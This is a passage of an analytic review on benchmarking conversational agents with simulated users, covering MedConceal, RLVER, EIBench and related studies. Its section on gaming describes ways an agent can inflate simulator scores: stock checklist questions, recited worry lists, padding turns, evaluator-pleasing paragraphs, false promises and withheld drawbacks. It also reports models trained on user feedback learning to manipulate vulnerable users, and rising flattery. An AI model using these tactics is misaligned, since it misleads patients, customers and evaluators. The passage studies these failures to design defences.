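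Because the original simulator and classifier were both Claude models, Chen replaced each in turn with a DeepSeek model. The gap in bias between non-buyers and buyers was 0.30 with the Claude models, 0.33 with the DeepSeek simulator and 0.35 with the DeepSeek classifier, so the result doesn't depend on one company's models.

### Permission to lose interest

Telling the simulator that it may be bored, curt or impatient hardly changed the gap in bias between buyers and non-buyers. When Chen did this, the bias for non-buyers fell from +0.40 to +0.10, but the bias for buyers went from +0.09 to −0.19, leaving a gap of 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction made the simulator act uninterested without making it any better at distinguishing who should be, and so only moved the error onto the buyers.

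That conclusion seems too strong, because such a gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A real parent knows things the conversation doesn't show, such as how much money the family has. Suppose that after a conversation, half of parents are privately keen, write a message at level 3 and later buy, while the other half write a message at level 0 and never buy. A perfect simulator would produce each message half the time, averaging level 1.5. It would therefore seem 1.5 levels too keen for the non-buyers and 1.5 levels too reluctant for the buyers. The gap would be 3 levels, even though the simulator had made no avoidable error.

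Because the simulator cannot know the outcome, a fairer test is its average bias over all parents. About 28% of the conversations ended in payment, and weighting Chen's figures for buyers and non-buyers accordingly gives an average bias of +0.31 before the instruction and +0.02 after it. The instructed simulator may therefore represent these parents as a group much better than Chen allows, although an average near zero could hide errors that cancel out. The original simulator's excess enthusiasm is a real fault, but the gap that remains after the instruction may not be.

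This matters for simulators such as MedConceal and the Cognitive User Simulator, which give simulated users hidden concerns that are reasons to refuse. Chen suggests controlling a simulator's cooperativeness with a separate model of willingness, but tested only simulators that had a demographic profile and a prompt. The study is good evidence that prompted simulators are too cooperative by default, but much weaker evidence about simulators that track willingness.

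The study has other limits. It covers one service in one language, and the users are parents who negotiate for their children and often refuse politely and indirectly. Language models assigned all the levels, and nobody compared them with people's labels. Each test covered a single message, so it's unclear whether the excess enthusiasm would grow or fade over a whole simulated conversation. Each test also compared the simulator with a real reply, so the tests left out the points where parents stopped answering, which is how many people walk away.

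### Persuading a program and persuading people

The game MindGames provides a rare comparison between a target that has to be questioned and human targets in the same task. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced the game, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extended it to human targets.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns everything. The persuader has to find out what the target knows and values in the "hidden" condition,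 while the "revealed" condition shows this information on the screen.

The first target was a program. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and it changed its choice only when the facts it had learned made another proposal better by its own values. Reciting every fact therefore failed, much as reassurance without questions fails with MedConceal's patients. With two helpful facts, two harmful ones and five that make no difference, a persuader who discloses *n* facts at random, with possible repeats, wins with probability

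*P* = (7/9)ⁿ × (1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The best choice is six disclosures, which win 7.5% of the time.

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They then replaced the program with people who played a role with assigned values, and finally with people who used their own values:

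| Target | Hidden: human persuaders / o3 | Revealed: human persuaders / o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% / 6% | 22% / 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% / 51% | 35% / 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% / 43% | 54% / 94% |

In the hidden condition, human persuaders succeeded almost five times as often as o3 with the program. In both experiments with human targets, that lead disappeared and the two did not differ significantly in that condition, so o3 did not clearly do better than humans either. A developer who had seen only the results with the program would have expected o3 to fail with people whenever it had to discover what they wanted.

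Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen given the facts disclosed in the role-play conversations. In the hidden condition, both kinds of persuader would have succeeded only 2% of the time. Nearly all their success with people therefore came by means that could not have affected the program's choice.

In one of those routes, people volunteered information. o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game about what the program knew or valued, but only 0.4 with human role-players, even though it still persuaded half of them. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might go along with the persuader. In 19% of the role-play games, the person's choice was better for them than the program's would have been, and it was never worse. When people used their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about.

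These were small experiments. In the hidden condition with role-players, human persuaders played 44 games and o3 played 43. The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games they ran because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. Agreeing to a policy proposal in a game is also very different from accepting medical care.

The result is still directly relevant to the reveal-before-address gate. A target that never volunteers anything is a good test of whether an agent asks, and o3's score of 6% reflected a real weakness. But the score poorly predicted how o3 would do with people, because most of them did not behave like the target. GPT-5.2's 7.7% success rate in MedConceal could be similar. It may be evidence that the model rarely draws out a hidden obstacle, but not that it would fail with most patients, since some of them would mention the ferry unprompted. The reserved simulator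 may better predict how the model would do with patients who really do keep quiet.

### Human rankings and human raters

*EIBench* provides more favourable evidence. It checks its rankings against an arena in which people chose between pairs of models, and presents the result as support for the rankings, although the two Gemini models did better with people than with the simulated users.

Even close agreement between rankings would not show that the simulated state matches people's reactions. People could rank the models in the same order as the simulator's scores do even if their anger did not fall by the logged amounts, or fell after different replies. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to choose a model, but it matters much more to one who uses the turn-by-turn changes to decide which reply helped.

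Liu and colleagues studied real companion conversations, which test changes of state more directly. These conversations support the disclosure gate's prediction about when people share deep material, but they give little support to the idea that progress through the gates predicts how deep people's disclosures eventually become.

The depth labels are also uncertain. When five people relabelled 145 items that simulated users might disclose, they could not reproduce the labels at the deepest level. This makes it hard to test whether trust leads to deep disclosure.

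The same five raters compared Liu and colleagues' Chinese-language simulator with real people. They saw the beginning of a real conversation and two next messages, one from the real person and one from the simulator. They took the simulator's message for the real one in 37.8% of 360 judgments; 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. In a separate task with 100 blind pairs matched by persona, they judged the simulator more like a real person in 68.3% of 300 judgments.

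The first result shows that people could often identify the simulator, and the second shows that it could still make a convincing impression. All five raters belonged to the research team, which weakens both results. More importantly, neither task tested whether the simulator opened up when the real person would have. The simulator's messages were also visibly shorter, with 53.5% having eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% of real people's. A developer could fix the length without making the simulated user's trust any more realistic.

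### What MedConceal leaves unconfirmed

No comparable test with patients exists for MedConceal. Han and colleagues took the hidden concerns from posts on a medical forum, and clinicians checked that the resulting cases were plausible. The researchers reasoned that people may tell an anonymous forum what they would keep from their own doctor. But they did not ask the posters whether they had deliberately withheld these concerns, and they warn against treating the labels as facts about anyone's mental state.

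The forum posts are better evidence for what patients worry about than for how those worries change. The person with the knee injury described the problem in a post, so we can tell from the thread that cost and travel were real obstacles. The thread doesn't show which question would have brought them up in a clinic, or whether a video appointment would have been enough, even though success in a MedConceal conversation depends on bringing out such worries and addressing them.

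Han and colleagues also had no human standardised patients, actors who could have played the same cases, so they could not check whether the clinicians who did well with the simulator also did well with a person. The 159 human clinicians knew they were talking to an AI system and may have been brisker or less sympathetic than usual. The patients come from a narrow group too, because people who post long medical questions in English tend to be comfortable with computers and writing.

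Comparing clinicians by experience tests the benchmark indirectly. If it measures clinical communication, more experienced clinicians might be expected to do better. Those with more than five years' experience succeeded in 45.1% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the benchmark, but it is at most weak evidence against it, since experience doesn't always improve communication.

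First language made a larger difference. In the discovery task, native English speakers got the simulated patients to reveal 68.8% of their concerns, while other clinicians got 50.4%, although all had reported being fluent. Real patients may also open up more to a clinician who speaks their language with complete ease. Or the turn evaluator and the word-overlap measure may favour certain phrasings, so that the simulator penalises good questions that are worded differently. Having an actor play the patient for both groups would help separate these explanations.

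Researchers could also apply Chen's method to recorded consultations, such as those Weiner and colleagues collected from US veterans' clinics. They would give the simulated patient the conversation from a real visit up to one of the clinician's questions, then check whether the simulated patient and the real one each mention an obstacle next. Real patients have private reasons that recordings don't show, so the researchers should compare averages over many patients instead of expecting a match in each case. Recordings would still miss concerns that patients never voiced, so the researchers would need to interview some patients privately after the visit.

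### Training simulators on people's evaluations

If a simulator's state doesn't change the way a real person's does, a developer could try to teach it from real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* does this with about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The simulator learns to write private thoughts and ratings before each message, as well as the message itself.

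However, the people in those conversations had not rated anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and wrote the thoughts and ratings the people might have had. The simulators therefore learned about satisfaction from another model's estimates, although they learned from real people's words.

The researchers tested the simulator's ratings on 909 conversations in which people had worked with a model on maths problems or a document. Each person gave one rating for the whole conversation, so the researchers averaged the simulator's ratings across turns before comparing the two. The table gives the rank correlations for simulators of three sizes. The last column uses a different set of conversations, with Gemini's estimates in place of human ratings.

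| Size (billions of parameters) | Prompted simulator and human ratings | Trained simulator and human ratings | Trained simulator and Gemini's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.394 |
| 12 | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.426 |
| 27 | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.449 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models. For the largest, the improvement was not statistically significant, and on the maths conversations alone the prompted version did slightly better than the trained one. A correlation of 0.4 is also modest. It means the simulator's ratings account for about 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in how people ranked the conversations.

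Larger trained simulators matched Gemini's estimates more closely but matched people no better. The two tests used different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but this is what one would expect if the extra capacity went into reproducing Gemini's estimates. Better labels may therefore help more than a larger simulator. The turn-by-turn accounts that participants gave in *AttuneBench* are the right kind of label, but 11 people are far too few to train on.

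Ordinary conversation logs can also lack the behaviour that a simulator most needs to learn from. When Liu and colleagues trained a simulator only on real companion conversations, its disclosures barely depended on how the companion behaved, with a contrast of 0.08 on their measure. Training only on conversations generated from their own gate rules gave 0.61. The companion had behaved well in only 2.28% of the real conversations they rated, so the simulator had few examples of what a person does when a companion earns their trust. The low contrast therefore doesn't show that the gate is false. But the two results do mean that the released simulator's tendency to open up came mainly from the designers' theory, and that real conversations contributed more to how it talks.

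Even accurate ratings from real people would measure their satisfaction, not their decisions. A parent may enjoy talking to the matchmaker and never pay, and the knee patient may rate the clinician highly and still miss the appointment. To give a simulator decision fidelity, a developer would need conversations linked to what people did afterwards, as Chen had with the payment records. For MedConceal, that would mean knowing which patients later got treatment.

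## How an agent or a benchmark designer can game the definition

An agent games state-defined success when it raises the projection without giving the help that the projection represents. In MedConceal, that would mean moving the patient's concern to "addressed" while the patient is no closer to treatment. The agent may do this unintentionally, by talking in a way that happens to score well under the rules. A benchmark designer can also distort the result by choosing rules that suit one agent. Some of these problems appear in published results, while others have so far only been inferred from the formulas.

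### Asking by category

An agent that knows MedConceal's four categories of concern can ask about each one in turn, with questions like "Do you have any financial or insurance-related concerns?" The same four questions would work for every patient, so they show little skill. Han and colleagues block any reveal on a turn where the evaluator detects such a question.

Only Qwen-3.5-9B did this often. In the eight-turn intervention runs, it asked by category in 41.7% of its turns, compared with 1.8% for the human clinicians and at most 1.6% for any other model. This didn't help, since few of its patients revealed their main concern. The block can't fully explain that result, however, because Qwen did hardly any better in the 20-turn runs, where it almost never asked by category.

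The block may also penalise good questions. A careful clinician would ask the knee patient "Is cost a problem for you?", even though the question is close to a category name. The evaluator has to distinguish a direct question from a recited checklist, and the human annotator who checked its decisions about reveals and addressing did not check this label separately.

### Listing common worries

An agent can list specific worries without naming their categories: "Some people can't afford the trip, can't get time off work, or are afraid of surgery." Such a list can score as a reveal because the formula counts word overlap with the hidden concern, and the block may miss it because no category is named.

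In an example with invented numbers, a turn's other features would give a reveal probability of 0.30. If the weight on word overlap is 3 and the list raises the overlap with the travel concern from 0 to 0.5, the sum inside the logistic function rises by 1.5 and the probability becomes 0.66, which is enough for the patient to reveal the concern immediately. The effect depends on how the program calculates overlap, which Han and colleagues don't specify. If it measures the share of the concern's words that appear in the turn, a longer list can raise the overlap but never lower it. If it also divides by the length of the turn, the extra words in a long list reduce the gain.

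A list like this can be legitimate, because hearing that other people struggle to pay for travel might make it easier for a patient to admit the same problem. It becomes gaming when the agent recites the list to everyone and ignores the answers. A designer could measure the problem by running a scripted agent that says the same few sentences to all 300 patients. If many of them reveal their concerns, the gate is too easy to open. This test is easy to run, but it only catches scripts that the designer thinks of.

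### Talking for longer

Every extra turn gives the simulator another chance to mark a concern as revealed, and a concern marked as revealed stays that way. In the longer version of MedConceal's discovery task, agents could stop at any point after turn 5 or continue to turn 20. The last column of the table shows F1 for the patients' specific concerns, not just their categories.

| Model | Average turns in longer runs | Concerns revealed: 8 turns → longer | F1 for specific concerns: 8 turns → longer |
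|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.4 | 43.1% → 93.4% | 0.193 → 0.079 |
| Doctor-R1 | 18.1 | 34.8% → 76.2% | 0.489 → 0.308 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 15.5 | 52.0% → 94.4% | 0.143 → 0.480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7 | 52.2% → 54.2% | 0.503 → 0.509 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 24.7% → 25.2% | 0.485 → 0.512 |

The three models with the longest conversations had the largest gains in reveal rate. For Qwen and Doctor-R1, the reveal rate more than doubled while the lists of concerns got worse. This is an observed case of gaming in the sense used here, although nothing suggests it was intentional. The models may have failed to retain what patients said, or the simulator may have recorded reveals too easily. In either case, the higher reveal rate overstates what the agent achieved.

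OpenBioLLM is an exception because its F1 rose along with its reveal rate. Longer conversations can therefore be better, and a designer shouldn't just penalise length.

Han and colleagues' software has an optional setting that raises the reveal thresholds as more concerns come out, which would slow down an agent that wins by persistence. But it would make a patient's third worry harder to discover than the first. Many real patients probably talk more easily once they have started. The user in the Cognitive User Simulator can hang up, which limits persistence more naturally. A patient simulator could also end the conversation when the clinician repeats questions or ignores answers.

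### Writing for the turn evaluator

MedConceal's turn evaluator scores each turn on the same features for every patient. An agent could learn one paragraph that scores well on most of these features and send it to the knee patient or to someone with a rash: "That sounds stressful. What worries you most about the plan? Take your time. We can usually work around practical problems, and if the swelling gets worse, call us the same day." The paragraph acknowledges emotion, invites the patient to share worries, gives them room to talk, addresses obstacles and offers safety advice.

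This route follows from the formulas, but the published runs give mixed evidence about how well it would work. Between the 8-turn and 20-turn intervention runs, Qwen's average turn grew from 29 to 76 words, and its judged empathy rose from 1.54 to 1.97 out of 2. Success rose only from 3.0% to 7.3%, even though Qwen had more than twice as many turns. In the discovery task, a similar change in style came with the jump in reveals to 93.4%. Long, considerate turns may therefore help an agent pass the first gate but help little when it also has a plan to promote.

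An agent trained to raise these scores could score much higher than one that merely has a polished style. Training would also make the agent more likely to use phrases that the evaluator overrates. The evaluator agreed well with a human annotator on ordinary turns written by clinicians, but that agreement could be much lower on replies that training has selected for high scores.

### Warmth, pressure and promises

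Some simulated users are too easy to please or persuade. Chen's simulated parents, for instance, considered an offer after a sales pitch far more often than real parents did. Training an agent on them would reward it for pitching more, even if real parents wrote "Busy" and left.

The Cognitive User Simulator limits this by making the user's willingness depend on progress on specific concerns, which leaves an agent less room to win by luck or charm. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simpler simulator that had only outward traits such as tone and politeness. That simulator often ended calls after nearly empty exchanges, with no clear reason for the user's decision. Three specialists reviewed 500 calls from each simulator, looking in the conversation for a reason for the user's decision. They found one in 71.4% of the simpler simulator's calls and 94.8% of the Cognitive User Simulator's.

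But a false promise can also be a reason. If a merchant worries about a fee, the agent could falsely say that it is refundable. The simulator penalises excessive promises only if it detects them, and the conversation may not show whether refunds exist. This risk follows from the design. Zhang and colleagues checked that the sales agent has the authority to deal with every concern in their collection, so an honest solution is available, but the agent may not offer it.

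### Relapse after the first success

MedConceal's 20-turn intervention runs stop at the first success, so there are no later turns in which to measure patients' doubts. The number of doubtful turns is therefore always zero, and their share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the zeros as evidence that patients stayed convinced.

The following invented conversation shows what this rule can hide:

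| Turn | What happens | Status if it can't move back | Status if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The patient says that the ferry is too expensive | Revealed | Revealed |
| 9 | The patient agrees to a video appointment | Addressed | Addressed |
| 10 | The clinician mentions a knee brace from a mainland shop, and the patient asks how to get it | Addressed | Addressed |
| 11 | The patient says that this still means paying for the ferry, and would rather wait | Addressed | Revealed |
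| 12 | The clinician suggests having it posted, but the patient is still unsure | Addressed | Revealed |

If the run stops at turn 9, it counts as a success with no recorded doubt. If it continues to turn 12, the patient expresses doubt in two of the three later turns. MedConceal's rule would still return "success", even if the status could move back. For the conversation to fail, the designer would also have to score the final status.

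Stopping early also removes the event that caused the relapse. The clinician mentioned the brace only on turn 10, so in the shorter run nobody would learn that the plan had a second travel cost. An agent trained under this rule has no incentive to raise such problems before the patient agrees and never has to deal with them afterwards.

The Cognitive User Simulator is partly protected because a merchant's willingness can fall, even though a resolved concern can't reopen. A merchant who has second thoughts can therefore refuse, but the record of concerns won't show which one came back.

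MedConceal's eight-turn runs may already contain some of the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at turn 5.2 on average, so if those runs continued through all eight turns, the patient had nearly three more turns in which to object.

### Training on the simulated user's state

Flaws in a state-based score matter most when the score is used to train an agent. An agent that wasn't trained on the score might exploit a flaw by accident, but training repeatedly rewards any reply that raises the score. The agent can then learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

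In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the rest, so an average score over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

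In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to support simulated users from SAGE. The reward was the user's emotion score at the end of a conversation of at most ten turns, divided by 100. The model's score on SAGE's benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. Wang and colleagues argue that emotion scores like these avoid the reward hacking seen with learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict how good a reply is. They call the scores deterministic and verifiable because the simulator derives each change through written reasoning about the user's personality, goals and conversation.

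This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the emotion score also comes from a neural network, here DeepSeek-V3, which rates how a reply makes the user feel. Determinism would only mean that the same reply always gets the same score, so an agent could exploit a wrong score every time. Calling the score "verifiable" is also misleading. Unlike a maths problem, an invented person's feelings have no correct answer that a program could compare the score with, so a reader can check only whether the simulator's reasons sound plausible.

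The written reasons are still more useful than a bare number, because a developer can look for strange ones. Wang and colleagues also used 500 scenarios with varied users and goals, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning a single preference. This variety helps against a stock phrase that pleases everyone, but less against a model that adapts its tactics to each user, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

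Wang and colleagues checked whether longer replies were a shortcut to higher emotion scores. The best model's replies were at first shorter than those of a version trained without explicit reasoning, and they got longer only after its scores had risen. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement, but this check doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as flattery.

During training, the model praised users much more and expressed what the researchers call deep empathy more than eight times as often. Advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could also mean that the simulated users liked praise. Their measure of whether a strategy works can't settle the question:

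contribution of a strategy = average change in the user's emotion score when the agent uses it

Praise can contribute heavily to the score because it helps the user or because the simulator overrates flattery. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users, scored their emotions and labelled the agent's strategies. Some of SAGE's users do want sincere praise, so part of the increase is appropriate. Finding out how much would require asking people whether they wanted the praise they got.

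The model's dependence on its training users is easier to see. Wang and colleagues made a more demanding version of the simulator, whose users accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies, down from 52.4%, and said less about their feelings. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with these users. The drop may only mean that these users were harder to help, but it shows that the score of 79.2 measures success with one fairly receptive population.

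### Do the gains carry over?

If training had only taught a model to exploit its simulator, the improvement should disappear on other tests. The table compares tests that closely resemble the training with tests that differ more:

| Model and training | Closer test: before → after | More distant test: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, *RLVER* | SAGE: 13.3 → 79.2 | Everyday chat with SAGE-style users: 37.8 → 62.1 |
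| Qwen3-8B, *EIBench* | *EIBench*, training simulator: −22.4 → +22.4 | SAGE: 16.3 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, *EIBench* | *EIBench*, training simulator: +3.4 → +28.7 | SAGE: 27.5 → 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *MICA* | EMPA: 15.7 → 58.2 | EQ-Bench: 54.5 → 55.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, *MICA* | EMPA: 68.9 → 84.2 | EQ-Bench: 74.0 → 75.7 |

EMPA is a benchmark of long emotional-support conversations, and *MICA* trained its models in an environment built from EMPA. EQ-Bench tests emotional understanding without a long conversation. Their scales differ, so a ten-point gain on one test isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on another.

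Every model improved on the more distant test, so training taught them more than how to exploit one simulator. The 8B model from *EIBench* also kept most of its gain with a simulator not used in its training, scoring +16.6.

On SAGE, *RLVER*'s model gained 65.9 points after training with SAGE's own simulated users, while *EIBench*'s 8B model gained 12.4 after training with a different simulator. Some of the difference must come from causes other than the choice of simulator, since the two projects used different base models and training methods, and only one of *EIBench*'s four kinds of scene is about comforting a distressed user. But a developer who saw only the 65.9-point gain could badly overestimate how much better the model had become at emotional support in general.

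In *MICA*, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the model that scored the replies. They trained each of four models separately with three different judges. For any one model, the choice of judge changed the final EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. The judges gave quite different amounts of reward for the same replies but broadly agreed on which kinds of empathy the replies provided. This is good evidence that the models weren't exploiting one judge's peculiarities. However, all three judges applied the same definition of empathy, so they could share its mistakes.

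The sales agents have the same limitation. They improved with all six simulators, but every simulator followed the same rules for resolving concerns. If an agent had learned to satisfy one of those rules with a vague assurance, that tactic might well have worked with all six.

The obvious next step is to test with people. *EIBench* reports human comparisons for the models on its leaderboard but not for its trained models, where they would be more informative.

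### Choices that favour one agent

A designer can change which agent wins by moving the scoring thresholds, without changing any conversation. In MedConceal, moving them can shrink Doctor-R1's large lead over Qwen to almost nothing. Han and colleagues tried candidate thresholds on earlier conversations and froze them before running the benchmark, which is good practice. Publishing how they chose among the candidates would be better still, because several settings might seem reasonable but favour different agents.

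The turn limit matters just as much. With eight turns, the best AI system succeeded 29.3% of the time, compared with 42.7% for human clinicians. With 20 turns, Doctor-R1 tied with the humans. A company selling an AI clinician would prefer the 20-turn comparison, while a sceptic could choose the eight-turn one.

Neither turn limit is completely fair. Han and colleagues chose eight turns because the human conversations averaged 8.2, but the human clinicians had ten minutes and could go past eight turns. About ten of their 128 successes came after turn 12. The AI systems in the eight-turn test had to stop at eight, but they could write much more in each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about 550 words per conversation at that limit, compared with about 250 for the humans. The fairest solution is to report success at several limits.

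The choice of simulated user can also favour a developer's own model. *EIBench* comes partly from the Alibaba team behind Qwen character models, and its main simulator is Qwen3-Max, which ranks much higher as an agent when it also plays the user. *EIBench* discloses this preference and justifies the choice by comparing simulators' rankings with people's. With the self-scored model left out, the ranking produced with Qwen3-Max as the user had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ranking, compared with 0.70 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. A less scrupulous developer could publish only the ranking that favours its model.

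Picking the best of several results can exaggerate progress even when the designer is careful. Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of training their customer-service agent on the same 559 simulated cases and deployed the one with the best combined score. At a true pass rate near 94%, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If four equally good agents had independent errors of that size, the top scorer would on average appear about one point better than it really was. The four accuracies ranged from 90.9% to 94.1%, with the three highest within 1.1 points. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading small differences as significant. Testing the chosen agent on new cases would remove the bias from picking the top scorer.

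### Simulations that supply their own answer

A success rate can also be too high when the agent doesn't try to game the test. For example, the simulated customer might give away the answer, or the order might move towards the expected outcome by itself. Jiang and colleagues' simulation guards against both problems by strictly separating roles.

They prevent the first by limiting what the simulated customer can use. If *K*₀ is what the customer knows at the start, the customer's usable knowledge at turn *t* is

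*K*ₜ = *K*₀ plus every reaction whose signal has appeared by turn *t*

A signal is something a real customer would notice, such as a message that the order has been delivered. To prevent the second, they let only executed actions, scheduled events and the passage of time change the order.

MedConceal is open to weaker versions of both problems. Turns that score well in general can release the travel concern and then mark it as addressed, even if the clinician never asked about travel or solved the ferry problem. This follows from the formulas, and Han and colleagues' results don't show how often it happens.

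A designer could borrow the idea of signals, so that the knee patient would mention the ferry only after the clinician asked about getting to appointments, proposed a visit or invited practical worries. This would prevent a pleasant but irrelevant turn from prompting the disclosure. But the designer would have to anticipate good questions, and a model would still have to recognise them in unfamiliar words. A clinician who asked, "What does a normal week look like for you?" might deserve an answer about the island but not get one because nobody had listed that question.

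### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum delay after the reveal | Succeeding with one persuasive sentence | A quick, complete solution has to wait |
| Several good turns in a row | Profiting from one scoring error | One underrated turn can undo real progress |
| Statuses that can move back | Keeping credit after the patient changes their mind | The agent may lose credit for honest bad news |
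| Continuing after success | Hiding a relapse | More turns, and possibly artificial objections |
| Simulators not used in training | Learning one model's preferences | More computation, and shared rules may keep the same flaw |
| A separate judge at the end | Writing for the turn evaluator | Another source of error, which training can also exploit |

Requiring several good turns in a row works well against random mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly approves 10% of bad turns and its errors are independent, it will approve three particular bad turns in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if it approves 90% of good turns, three good turns in a row will pass only 73% of the time. The rule also gives almost no protection against a phrase that the evaluator consistently overrates, because the agent can repeat it three times.

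Continuing for five turns after each of Doctor-R1's 128 successes would add 640 turns to a test that already used about 4,650, an increase of only roughly 14%. Making those turns realistic is harder, because a simulated patient whose problem is solved may invent a new objection just to keep the conversation going. The patient should therefore be able to say goodbye, and the designer could use the extra turns to introduce an ordinary complication, such as the brace.

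A more serious side effect of letting the status move back is that an agent trained on the final status could learn to withhold unwelcome facts. In the invented conversation, the clinician had succeeded until they told the truth about the brace. Withholding it would have been worse for the patient than an honest conversation that ended in doubt. A designer who adds relapse should also check whether the agent disclosed the important drawbacks and risks, and should fail an agent that got agreement by hiding them.

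Training on a harder simulator can produce a worse agent. When Wang and colleagues trained on their more demanding users, the best model scored 66.4 on SAGE, compared with 79.2 after training on the ordinary ones. It also scored lower with the demanding users themselves, 44.7 compared with 59.6. They suggest that users who rarely respond well give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. A developer may therefore do better to train with moderately receptive users and save the guarded ones for testing.

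A separate judge is most useful when it checks for something the agent could sacrifice to raise the main score. Jiang and colleagues' failed agent, which handed nearly every customer to human staff, had a low rate of confirmed faults but a combined score of only 56.61, compared with 96.07 for the version they deployed. Averaging the two measures exposed this extreme case, but it can also hide a smaller loss. The deployed version passed 94.1% of cases, down from its predecessor's 95.17%, but had a higher combined score because its fault rate had fallen from 4.11% to 1.97%. For a medical agent, a designer should set a minimum for safety and honesty instead of letting a higher success rate compensate for them. The developer should also keep that judge's scores out of training, or the agent can learn to satisfy the judge as it learned to satisfy the simulator.
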